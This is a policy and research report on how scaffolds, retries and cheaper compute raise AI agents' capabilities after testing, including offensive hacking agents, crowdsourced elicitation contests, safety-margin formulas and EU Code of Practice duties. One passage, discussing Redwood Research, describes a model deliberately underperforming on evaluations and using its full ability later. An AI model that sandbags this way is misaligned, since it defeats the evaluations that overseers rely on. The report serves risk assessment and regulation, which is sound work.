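*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025), a paper by a Princeton-led team, applied the attacker-budget approach to hacking. The imaginary attacker had eight hours of computation on an Nvidia H100 chip, at a cost of less than $36. The attacker started with a public scaffold and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, and could not use a stronger model or outside knowledge. The tasks came from InterCode-CTF, the set of high-school-level hacking puzzles, with 54 used for development and 36 for the final test.

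They tested five ways to improve the agent:

- repeating the whole attempt
- allowing more rounds of commands within each attempt
- having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful runs
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow and test each version on the development tasks.

The original agent solved 58% of the test puzzles on a single attempt. With the $36 budget, the attacker could raise this rate by more than 40% in relative terms, which implies a success rate above 81%. Rewriting the instructions worked best and needed only one extra model call per attempt. It beat simple repetition because the agent stopped trying the same failed approach.

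Fine-tuning on 33 successful runs also helped with new puzzles. When the researchers trained the model for longer, its attempts became more alike, so repeated attempts added less. Redesigning the workflow, the option closest to building a new scaffold, produced some better agents but used a lot of computation because each design had to be run on the development tasks. An attacker with more money might therefore gain more from a new scaffold than this experiment suggests.

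Most of the cheap methods work only if the attacker can retry. An attacker can study a copied program as often as necessary, but a login page may lock an account after a few wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues recommend assessing the two situations separately. For attacks that allow only one try, they compare agents by their success on a single attempt.

The 40% figure is probably specific to this model and these fairly easy puzzles. It also compares many attempts with one, so a test that allowed ten attempts would have found part of the gain. However, real attackers can download better scaffolds and use stronger models, neither of which the experiment allowed.

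Developers' own tests covered only some of these methods. Anthropic allowed 30 attempts per task when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI measured o3's success over 12 attempts. Wei and colleagues do not list either company as having tried rewritten instructions, self-training or redesigned workflows. They recommend that evaluators at least increase the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped.

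### Elicitation by contest

One evaluator may overlook a method that another would try. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) propose paying outsiders to compete for the best result. Their organization, Palisade Research, tested the idea in March 2025 by opening two hacking contests to AI agents.

The first contest had 20 challenges, a prize pool of $7,500 and 403 registered teams, nearly all of them human. Palisade had chosen the difficulty so that its own existing agent would solve about half of the challenges. That agent solved 14, while four other AI agents solved 19, and the best AI team finished in the top 5%. But one of those four was also Palisade's, made by giving Claude Code a prompt for hacking contests, so Palisade could have found most of the improvement by trying a second scaffold.

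The other contest was harder, with 62 challenges and more than 8,000 teams. An outside team's agent, CAI, solved 20 and finished in the top 10%. Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2. About two-thirds of the challenges required connecting to another machine, and Palisade had not designed its scaffold for that. If Palisade had tested alone, it would have reported a success rate of 8% instead of 32%. The contest did not require every agent to use the same model, so some of the difference may come from CAI's choice of model.

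The prize money alone was a weak incentive. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their scaffold, so even the whole prize pool would have paid them only $15 an hour. Another participant spent 17 hours adapting existing scaffolds and also solved 19 challenges in the first contest. Palisade invited nine companies that build AI hacking tools, and none took part, although CAI's team entered without an invitation. Petrov and Volkov suspect such companies already have customers and don't need to prove themselves in public.

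Contests would work less well for the most sensitive assessments. A developer would have to give outsiders access to an unreleased model, and a public contest in biological weapons design would spread the knowledge the assessment is meant to help contain. Hundreds of hacking contests are already held every year, and Petrov and Volkov argue that modest funding could add AI teams to many of them.

### Whether a test can set an upper bound

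However many scaffolds evaluators try, another one might succeed. Barnett and Thiergart argue that behavioral tests therefore can't establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. A failed test would show that the model lacks an ability only if evaluators knew they had elicited its best possible performance, and they have no principled way to know that.

They add that models can learn from their prompts. A model that can do only some parts of a dangerous task might learn the others from an attacker's examples or instructions. A model that narrowly fails at every part might need only a little help with each. Testing the parts separately would not reveal either possibility.

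This argument is logically sound, and none of the steps above overcomes it. A flat budget curve, or a second team that fails to beat the score, makes a large improvement less likely but does not rule it out.

To judge the risk of misuse, evaluators only need to know what people could get the model to do, as Barnett and Thiergart accept. If evaluators are better at elicitation than any likely attacker, their failure to elicit a dangerous ability is good evidence that attackers would fail too. Until an attacker gets the weights, evaluators can have important advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to fine-tune it for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluators very probably aren't that good at elicitation. They also note that the abilities of the most capable states are secret, so evaluators can't be sure of surpassing them.

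Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. One, human-bounding elicitation, estimates the most a person could achieve by prompting, fine-tuning or building a scaffold for the model. Testers stand in for attackers, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how the two groups compare. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors representing terrorists who work alone. The contractors would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the terrorists.

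Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the most a model itself might do if real use brings out behavior that the tests did not. For example, a model might deliberately underperform in a test and use its full ability later. In that case, the skill of human attackers doesn't limit what the model can do, so it is not enough for evaluators to outperform them. Evaluators may be able to train the underperformance away, but Redwood considers it an open empirical question how well this works. Barnett and Thiergart's objection therefore remains much stronger for autonomous AI systems than for misuse.

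Even for misuse, a bound set by human testers holds only under current conditions. When someone publishes a better scaffold, the testers can use it too, so they can keep up with a small group of attackers. But they cannot match the entire machine learning community, which might spend years improving an open-weight model. Redwood suggests that developers forecast such improvements and repeat their tests as scaffolds improve. Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it, so they have to base the decision to release it on a forecast.

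## Forecasting scaffold gains and turning the forecast into a safety margin

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer has to judge how capable agents built on the model will be in two or five years. A numerical forecast requires a unit for measuring scaffold gains and an estimate of how fast they arrive. Researchers have a workable unit for some techniques, but their estimates of the rate are little better than guesses.

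### Measuring a gain in training computation

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test may be a very different improvement from a ten-point gain on a bug-fixing test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) makes such gains comparable by expressing each as the extra training computation that would produce the same improvement. It covers post-training enhancements, which are techniques that improve a model after its main training run, such as scaffolds, better prompts and fine-tuning.

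The compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement is C′/C, where C is the training computation of a model that uses the enhancement and C′ is the training computation a model would need to get the same benchmark score without it. The definition assumes that developers use the training computation as efficiently as possible in both cases.

Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running their own experiments. They looked for cases where a smaller model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. In each case, the larger model's training computation divided by the smaller model's is a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those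 tests was more than 20. On translation the gain was about 1, meaning no real improvement, although one of the tools was a translation system.

Where no such pair existed, the researchers sometimes assumed that a score rises by the same number of points each time training computation grows by the same factor. In one case, a better way of training a checker had raised a mathematics score by 8 points, while roughly 200 times more training computation had raised it by 20. They therefore estimated that the better checker training was equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8, times more training computation.

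Their clearest figure for a scaffold comes from LATS, in which an agent explores several lines of action, tests them and continues with the most promising. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. By common estimates, GPT-4 took ten times as much computation to train, so the scaffold's gain was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training computation. The scaffold also used about 80 times as much computation on each problem.

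Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Epoch AI's article of the same title gives the range as 5 to 20 times, for less than 1% of the training cost. The 1% figure covers only the one-time fine-tuning. Running the improved model sometimes cost 100 times as much as before.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they describe models from about 2020 to 2023. Companies now routinely use several of the techniques when building models, including step-by-step reasoning and training on instructions. Current models already have those gains, so nobody can add them again.

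### One conversion, and where the unit fails

With an enhancement that has a gain of 5, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about the estimate for GPT-3.5, would match an unenhanced model trained with 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵, so the enhancement covers 70% of the distance from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on a logarithmic scale. But the match holds only for the task used to measure the gain. A calculator, for example, would let the smaller model catch up only in arithmetic. The enhancement also leaves the model's training computation unchanged, so a rule that covers only models above some amount of training computation would not account for the improvement.

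The unit works worst for agents, which matter most here. A model without a scaffold cannot browse the web or run code, however much computation went into training it, so for tasks that require these abilities, C′ does not exist and the gain is undefined. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for most of the scaffolds they reviewed. They suggested comparing two scaffolds instead of comparing an agent with a bare model, but in 2023 there was little data for this. Researchers have since run many such comparisons, but they no longer know how much computation went into training most leading models, because companies have stopped publishing it.

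A very large gain can also mean that extra training barely helps on the chosen benchmark. For fine-tuning and majority voting on a set of difficult mathematics problems, the straight-line method gave a gain of 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausibly high. Their figure of 9 for step-by-step reasoning is probably too high as well, since the larger model in that comparison was trained on too little data for its size. They also found smaller gains with newer models. Researchers who introduce a technique tend to report the benchmarks on which it looks best.

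### Why the gains do not multiply

Two techniques with gains of 5 and 4 have a combined gain of 20 only if each helps as much with the other in place as it does alone.

Suppose tenfold more training computation raises a score by 15 points, and two techniques each raise it by 10. Each technique then has a gain of 10^(10/15), or about 4.6, and the product of the two gains is 21.5. If the techniques fix entirely different tasks, the score rises by 20 points and the combined gain is 21.5. If each technique fixes half the tasks that the other fixes, the score rises by only 15 points and the combined gain is 10. If they fix the same tasks, the second technique adds nothing and the gain stays at 4.6.

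Some real results show this kind of overlap. Minerva, a model that Google fine-tuned on scientific papers, had an estimated gain of 5 on a set of school mathematics problems. Adding majority voting, in which the model answers many times and submits the most common answer, raised the gain only to 6. On multiple-choice science questions, voting raised it from 5 to 12. Voting therefore multiplied the gain by 1.2 in the first case and by 2.4 in the second.

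DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode combined six enhancements. As its developers added them one at a time, the share of problems that a version with about a billion parameters solved went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. Three of the steps lowered the score slightly, though chance may explain that. All six together had a gain of about 6.

The product can also be too low. For example, repeated attempts and a good checker can achieve more together than their separate gains suggest. Davidson and colleagues suspect that gains more often overlap, leaving the combined gain well below the product, but they found too few studies that measured techniques both separately and together to confirm this.

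### SaferAI's attempt at a trend

A regulator cannot infer from a single gain how fast gains accumulate. Eli and Joel, two researchers contributing to risk assessments at SaferAI, tried to extend the 2023 survey into a trend over time. They wanted to know how much more capable a model becomes as people enhance it after its weights are published, stolen or leaked. They produced "very rough estimates" of the yearly rate, warned that the work contained a lot of guesswork, and concluded that the existing data were insufficient.

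The survey was a weak basis for a trend. It used one paper per enhancement, mostly gave lower bounds, and drew on models of different sizes and different benchmarks. The trend line could rise simply because later papers used benchmarks on which training helps less. Eli and Joel also did not know how well enhancements combine, which affects any yearly rate because new techniques are added to those already in use. They called for experiments on combinations and for tests on dangerous capabilities, since an average gain over ordinary tasks may be a poor guide to them.

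### A forecast that can be checked

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted benchmark scores from models' release dates instead of their training computation. They fitted a straight line between the release dates of leading models and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve between those ratings and benchmark scores. When they tested this method on six older benchmarks, using earlier models to predict later ones, the typical error was about 9.5 percentage points.

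They made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, the set of bug-fixing tasks. The low-elicitation forecast used 17 models that they had run in one simple scaffold, with a command line, a Python tool, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. The high-elicitation forecast also included the best results on public leaderboards. For early 2026 they predicted about 55% with low elicitation and 85% with high elicitation. (The paper's abstract has 54% and 87%.)

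The low forecast was much too low. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, released in May 2025, solved 65% of the tasks with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold about as simple as theirs. The high forecast was closer and may have been slightly early. In *ExecCritic*, GPT-5.6, a mid-2026 model, reached 85.7% with the help of AI-written tests. That was only one scaffold, so another agent may have reached 85% sooner.

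Pimpale and colleagues also expected the best agents to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Later in 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 93% to 95% of the tasks that Liu and Han compared, which fits that interval. However, Liu and Han used only part of the benchmark, and by then its solutions had leaked into training data.

The error in the gap between the two forecasts matters more for scaffold overhang. Pimpale and colleagues expected elaborate scaffolds to add about 30 points in early 2026, roughly the gain they had found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenHands scored only 5.5 points higher than mini-SWE-agent. A regulator who had set a safety margin by extending the earlier gap would have made it far too large for bug fixing.

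The same method could also produce too small a margin on other tasks. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the forecasts for January 2026 were 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues thought this gap was smaller because people had put far less effort into building scaffolds for Cybench. A small gap may therefore only mean that people haven't worked much on scaffolds yet, which is probably normal for dangerous tasks.

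Both forecasts combine the effects of better weights and better scaffolds, because each successive point on their trend lines is a newer model. Setting a safety margin requires an estimate of how much a model's capabilities grow after its weights are fixed.

### When expensive scaffolds become affordable

Falling costs could put existing scaffolds within reach of more people, even if nobody invented another. Scaffolds that search, retry or start many subagents can be expensive, as the 80-fold cost of LATS shows. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Li (2026) estimated from chip sales that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity alone. The larger figure is based on an index, described in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, that also counts memory and communication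 between chips.

AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 each on average. Suppose a scaffold like LATS raised that to $800. If prices fell as fast as capacity grew, the same run would cost about $174 after one year, $38 after two and $8 after three, which is less than the simpler agent's original $10.

Prices will probably not fall as fast as capacity grows. Part of the growth comes from companies buying more chips, which does not make any single run cheaper if demand grows too. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

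Another Epoch AI analysis seems to point the other way, but it compares different models. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games, using the cheapest model that could reach it, had fallen about 13-fold a year. In their main example, o3 cost 30 cents per question in early 2025, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna cost 0.04 cents. An attacker gets that saving by switching to the new model. The cost of running the old weights in a better scaffold may have fallen much less.

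AISI's results allow a rough estimate of what larger token budgets could do for a fixed model. When the token limit was raised 20-fold, leading models could reliably do hacking tasks about 7 times as long. If the same relationship held for larger budgets, 4.6 times as many tokens would allow tasks about 2.7 times as long, and 2.6 times as many would allow tasks about 1.9 times as long. This growth requires no new scaffold, so it is not strictly scaffold overhang, but a margin meant to cover what attackers can do for a given amount of money still has to include it.

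### The margin as a formula

Let m be the ability an evaluator measured, and T the threshold. Let u be the elicitation gap written as a factor, so that u = 1.5 means the best existing methods would have shown 1.5 times as much ability. Let g be the factor by which better scaffolds raise the ability of the same weights each year. After t years the best agent has an ability of m × u × gᵗ, and the finding that the model is below the threshold holds while

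m × u × gᵗ < T

Solving for t gives the time for which the result remains valid:

t < ln(T / (m × u)) / ln g

As an illustration, suppose a model has a measured time horizon of 10 hours, the threshold is 40 hours and u = 1.5. The best existing scaffold would already give the model a horizon of 15 hours, which could grow by a factor of 40/15, or about 2.7, before reaching the threshold. The result therefore holds for 1.4 years if scaffolds double the horizon every year (g = 2), or 0.7 years if they quadruple it (g = 4).

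The table shows how long the result holds, in years, for other values of u and g.

| Yearly growth g | No elicitation gap (u = 1) | u = 1.5 | u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A poor test leaves less margin even before any new scaffold appears. With u = 3, the best existing methods would already give a horizon of 30 hours, and even slow growth would push it past the threshold in under two years. Closing the elicitation gap is therefore valuable, and evaluators can do it immediately.

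A developer can also use the formula to find the longest measured horizon that would permit a release. To stay below 40 hours for two years with u = 1.5, the measured horizon would have to be under 6.7 hours if g = 2 and under 1.7 hours if g = 4.

Davidson and colleagues describe a simpler "safety buffer", in which the developer lowers the success rate that counts as passing. They cite a 2023 policy under which Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and considered the threshold met if the model passed half the tasks. Going from 10% to 50% on a task multiplies the odds of success by nine. By Bulut's estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a scaffold would have to be about 2.4 standard deviations better than the one tested to produce that gain. Without an estimate of g, a developer cannot tell whether the buffer will last six months or ten years.

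### Releases with no end date

For a model that a company runs on its own computers, t is only the time until the next test. If the company in the example retests every six months, it needs room for growth by a factor of 1.4 if g = 2, or 2 if g = 4. It has room for a factor of 2.7, which is enough in both cases.

An open-weight release has no such date. If scaffolds keep lengthening the horizon by a constant percentage each year, however small, the model eventually crosses any threshold. At 10% a year, the example model crosses after about ten years. If scaffolds doubled the horizon annually, a model with a measured horizon of six minutes would cross after about eight years. Taken literally, the rule would forbid every open-weight release, including those of models that nobody considers dangerous.

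A regulator could avoid this by choosing a cutoff date. After a few years, newer open-weight models may be so much better that an attacker would no longer bother with the old one. But whether an old model is still dangerous would then depend on what other developers had released since.

The other option is to assume that gains level off. If scaffolds can never raise the model's ability by more than a total factor of G, the condition becomes m × u × G < T, which does not depend on time. In the example, the release would be acceptable permanently if G were below about 2.7.

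Whether the horizon reaches the 40-hour threshold depends on how quickly scaffold gains slow down. Suppose scaffolds double the horizon in the first year, and each later year brings half as much improvement as the year before, measured on a logarithmic scale. The horizon then grows by factors of 2, 1.41, 1.19 and so on, passing the threshold before the end of the second year and approaching 60 hours. If each year instead brings a quarter as much improvement as the last, the first year looks the same, but the horizon approaches 37.8 hours and never reaches the threshold.

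After a model's release, gains from scaffolds have sometimes grown quickly and sometimes not at all. GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite rose tenfold within months, while Qwen Code's success rate showed no clear improvement after its first few tested releases. Davidson and colleagues expected techniques such as majority voting to bring a one-time gain, and techniques such as agent designs and tool use to keep improving. They also noted that larger models often benefit more from new techniques, so a ceiling that holds for a small model may be too low for a large one.

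### METR's version

METR's 2024 example protocol includes an adjustment for later improvement that plays the same role as gᵗ. It is meant to cover what the model might do after "n months of elicitation effort" or further training. METR gave no number for the adjustment, but suggested starting from its GPT-4 experiments and working out how the score rises with elicitation effort.

METR's scoring method sorts tasks into levels, each covering tasks four times as long as the level below, and adds up the agent's average success rates on all the levels to get a total L. The horizon in hours is 4ᴸ/60, so a fourfold margin adds 1 to L, the equivalent of one full level. To go from 1.7 hours to 6.8 with no change on the other levels, the agent in METR's example would have to solve 100% of the tasks lasting one to four hours instead of 50%, and 60% of the day-long ones instead of 10%. An evaluator can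 read the transcripts and consider whether a better scaffold could plausibly achieve that.

The protocol's nearest thing to a numerical margin is METR's cautious one-hour bound. It allows for training a successor with up to four times the computation, and in setting it METR counted a risk of catastrophe above 0.1% as substantial. The bound must include some allowance for later scaffolds, but METR did not say how much. If the true danger point were 40 hours, as in the example above, a score of one hour with u = 1.5 would leave room for 4.7 years of yearly doubling or 2.4 years of yearly quadrupling.

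Leading models' time horizons passed one hour some time ago. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5, from August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR calculates this newer measure differently, but the difference is probably too small to bring GPT-5 under the bound. A developer of a leading model can no longer rely on the one-hour rule and would have to estimate the allowance itself.

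### How well anyone knows the inputs

The measured ability m is known more accurately than the other three inputs, but only for short horizons. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In the worked example, the best existing scaffold already gives a horizon of 15 hours. If scaffolds doubled that every year, the model's horizon would pass 16 hours in about five weeks. METR's tasks could then no longer show whether the forecast was on track or whether the model had crossed 40 hours.

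Those tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all kinds of economically valuable work, so a safety margin measured in hours of programming cannot be applied directly to biology.

Evaluators can estimate u by having another team try to beat the score. Results so far vary widely. METR found no significant gain from using Claude Code or Codex in place of its own scaffolds, which suggests that u is near 1. But in Palisade's harder hacking contest, an outside agent solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's best agent. According to METR, a month of failed attempts to elicit much better performance is moderately good evidence that nobody else could do so without a large effort. METR adds that general progress with agents might later make such gains much easier, and a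 second team cannot test for that.

The threshold T depends on how much ability an attacker or an autonomous agent would need to cause a catastrophe. In 2024, METR had no general mapping from scores to safeguards that it felt able to defend. An error in T has the same effect as an error of equal proportion in m or u. If the true threshold is 20 hours instead of 40, then at g = 2 the example result holds for about 5 months instead of 17.

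The growth rate g is the least certain input. Most published histories of fixed models report success rates on one benchmark, and a rise from 20% to 40% cannot be converted into hours unless we know how long the newly solved tasks take. Converting compute-equivalent gain into g requires knowing how the time horizon scales with training computation. A yearly gain of 5 would mean g = 5 if the time horizon grew in proportion to training computation, but g = 2.2 if it grew with the square root. In the worked example, the result would hold for about seven months in the first case and 15 in the second.

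Researchers could estimate g without waiting for future scaffolds. Many open models from 2024 are still available with their original weights, as are many scaffolds from that year. Running these models in both the old scaffolds and the best current ones, on tasks with known human completion times and with equal token budgets, would show how much two years of scaffold development had added. Repeating the runs in current scaffolds with the larger token budget that the same money now buys would show the effect of cheaper computation. The test might still miss some of the gain, because engineers design current scaffolds for current models, and an attacker could adapt one to an old model.

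## What the EU code of practice requires

European Union rules already require some developers to allow for capability gains after a model is tested, but they don't specify how large a gain to assume. The requirement is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025.

### Whom the chapter binds

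The chapter sets out one way to comply with Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Article 55 applies to companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the legal text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, these companies must evaluate their models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. The article does not mention scaffolds, so the detail on them comes from the code.

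Signing the code is voluntary. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI signed this chapter only. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two major developers of open-weight models, are not on the list. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 in some other way. The research organization GovAI notes in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* that the Commission also draws on the code when it judges such alternatives. The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

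The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's availability and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts only in 2027 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

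The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before enforcement began. The unit will probably have to rely heavily on the companies' own tests.

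### Which scaffolds a developer has to test

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for "AI systems", the products people build from them. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent usually counts as a system that contains a model. The chapter covers only models, which might suggest that scaffolds fall outside it.

Recital (b) of the chapter rules out that reading. Risk assessment should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", any "other software into which the model may be integrated" and the computing resources available when the model runs. A scaffold is such software, and the computing resources correspond to the token budget. A recital guides interpretation without itself creating a duty, but Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's code makes this a requirement.

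Under Appendix 3.2, signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and minimize the risk of under-elicitation. The appendix names scaffolding, tools, prompts, fine-tuning and extra computation as ways to do this. The glossary defines "state of the art" as going beyond "best practice", which means what the providers of such models accept as best. A signatory therefore can't defend a weak scaffold by pointing out that its competitors use the same one.

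The appendix also sets two minimums. One is that the elicitation must match what the relevant misuse actors could achieve. Each company writes its own risk scenarios, so it largely decides who those actors are. The code describes an attacker in detail only in its rules against theft of a model's weights. That attacker is a group comparable to ten experienced security professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The attacker that Wei and colleagues studied had $36. A company that planned only for attackers with budgets like that would meet this minimum while spending little, though the general rule would still require state-of-the-art elicitation.

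The other minimum requirement is that the test must match how people are likely to use the model, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Likely uses include integrations that are planned or under consideration for the model, as well as those already used with similar models if the company knows about them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model.

Suppose a company is about to release a model and knows that attackers already run a roughly equally capable one in Artex, the public hacking scaffold. The company then has to test its model in an equivalent scaffold unless it can rule out such use. A company that hosts the model might be able to block that use, but one that publishes the weights could hardly do so.

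Except for planned integrations, these minimums concern existing scaffolds. The glossary defines elicitation as measuring the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". This phrase more naturally means what testers could attain with present methods, because the code deals with later gains separately, through the safety margin. It could also be read as including capabilities that later scaffolds might bring out.

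Appendix 3.4 also requires that evaluators have enough computation for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that would lower the score. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In most cases an independent outside evaluator must also test the model, with comparable time and access.

### The margin for error and later gains

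Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define "systemic risk tiers", the code's version of capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The signatory then compares the model with the tiers, leaves a safety margin, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The margin has to account for uncertainty and change of three kinds:

- sources of risk, for example "capability improvements after the time of assessment"
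- the assessment itself, for example under-elicitation or the past accuracy of similar assessments
- safeguards, which people may get around or switch off.

The example of under-elicitation corresponds to the elicitation gap. Capability improvements after the assessment include scaffold overhang, though the measure does not name scaffolds. Appendix 1.3.3 supports this reading because it lists access to tools and computational power among the sources of systemic risk, and a new scaffold that gives a model better tools changes one of those sources. Past accuracy also matters, since a company whose earlier models did much better after release than in its tests has evidence that its margin was too small.

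Measure 4.2 requires a company to act before going ahead if the risk is unacceptable or if the company can reasonably foresee that it will soon become so, though the code does not define "soon". If its engineers expect a scaffold under development to push a model into a higher tier within weeks, the company cannot rely on the model's current score being below that tier.

### Changes after release

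Before release, a signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify why the risk is acceptable, give details of the safety margin, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A company could write, for example, that its justification no longer holds if any public scaffold raises the model's score on a hacking test above 45%. Under Measure 7.3, the signatory must also describe how it elicited the model's capabilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A reviewer could check those samples for spurious failures.

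Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's code requires companies to monitor a model for as long as they offer it. The code lists methods they should consider, including public leaderboards, community evaluations and watching software repositories and forums. A better scaffold would probably appear first in these places. Companies must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators could then try new scaffolds without waiting for the company.

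A company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification "has been materially undermined". Measure 7.6 gives several examples. A condition stated in the report may have come true. The model's capabilities may have changed through further training, "access to additional tools" or more computation. People may be integrating the model into other systems in new ways. There may have been a serious incident, or new evidence may suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate. The update also requires a new risk assessment, but the company can reuse the parts that are still appropriate.

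For its most capable models, a company must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip a regular report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can do, tends to do and has access to) have not changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an approved reference model. Even when exempt from a regular report, the company must update the justification if new evidence undermines it.

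The exception for similarly safe models may miss some overhang. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, and the company must not know of any difference that would materially increase the risk. But two models can score the same on an easy test and perform differently in a fuller scaffold. The code does require a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for this comparison. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another or carry out the assessments it skipped.

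### When someone else builds the scaffold

The code does not state whether a company must update its report when an outsider publishes a better scaffold and the company has changed nothing. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a different part of the code by its wording, context and purpose. For Measure 7.6, all three suggest that the company must update its report.

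Under the code's wording, the duty depends on whether the justification has weakened, regardless of who caused it. The examples about tools and integrations do not mention the provider, and the glossary defines the use of a model as use by the signatory "or other actors". Measure 7.6 also has a stricter rule for deliberate changes to a model, which requires the provider to finish its new assessment before releasing the change. That suggests the general duty also covers changes the provider did not make. The chapter's purpose is to control systemic risk, and an attack does the same damage whether the provider or someone else wrote the scaffold.

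A company could object that only the agent has changed, not the model. This objection is weaker if the new scaffold adds tools, because the glossary includes versions of a model "with access to different tools" among those an assessment may need to cover. The objection is stronger if the scaffold only improves the instructions or retries failed attempts. Even then, a large enough gain would suggest that the original assessment was inaccurate, which is a separate ground for an update.

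Another objection is that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only in a particular agent design, set of tools and environment, as *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of the Act, points out. This is a good reason not to blame a company for failing to test a scaffold that didn't exist, but a weaker reason for ignoring the scaffold once it is public. The time allowed for an update starts only when the company becomes aware of the problem.

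Whoever writes a scaffold may have few duties under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most of the Act's substantive requirements for AI systems apply only to "high-risk" ones, such as safety components of regulated products and systems for use in eight listed areas. A free, general-purpose scaffold might not count as high-risk, and the high-risk rules do not take effect until December 2027 or August 2028. In many cases, then, nobody would have a duty to respond to an outside scaffold if the model's provider did not.

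### A model that passes in January

A hypothetical company's risk tier for hacking begins at a score of 60% on a set of test tasks. To leave a 15-point margin, the company releases a model only if it scores 45% or less. The company tests a new model with the best public scaffolds and its own, and the highest score is 40%, so it releases the model in January. In June, an unrelated group publishes a much better scaffold that works with the same weights.

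The company did not breach the testing requirement in January, because the June scaffold was neither in use nor planned. Whether it complied with the code as a whole depends on whether 15 points was an appropriate margin given what the company knew in January.

By June, the company's monitoring should have picked up a scaffold that was attracting attention. The company could start with a quick automated test, since Measure 1.2 calls for lighter evaluations at trigger points it chooses in advance. The company's next obligations depend on the result.

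If the model now scores 43%, the January justification still holds and the company need not update its report immediately. But if a six-monthly report is due in July, the tests behind it should include the new scaffold or an equally good one, because the new scaffold is now part of the state of the art.

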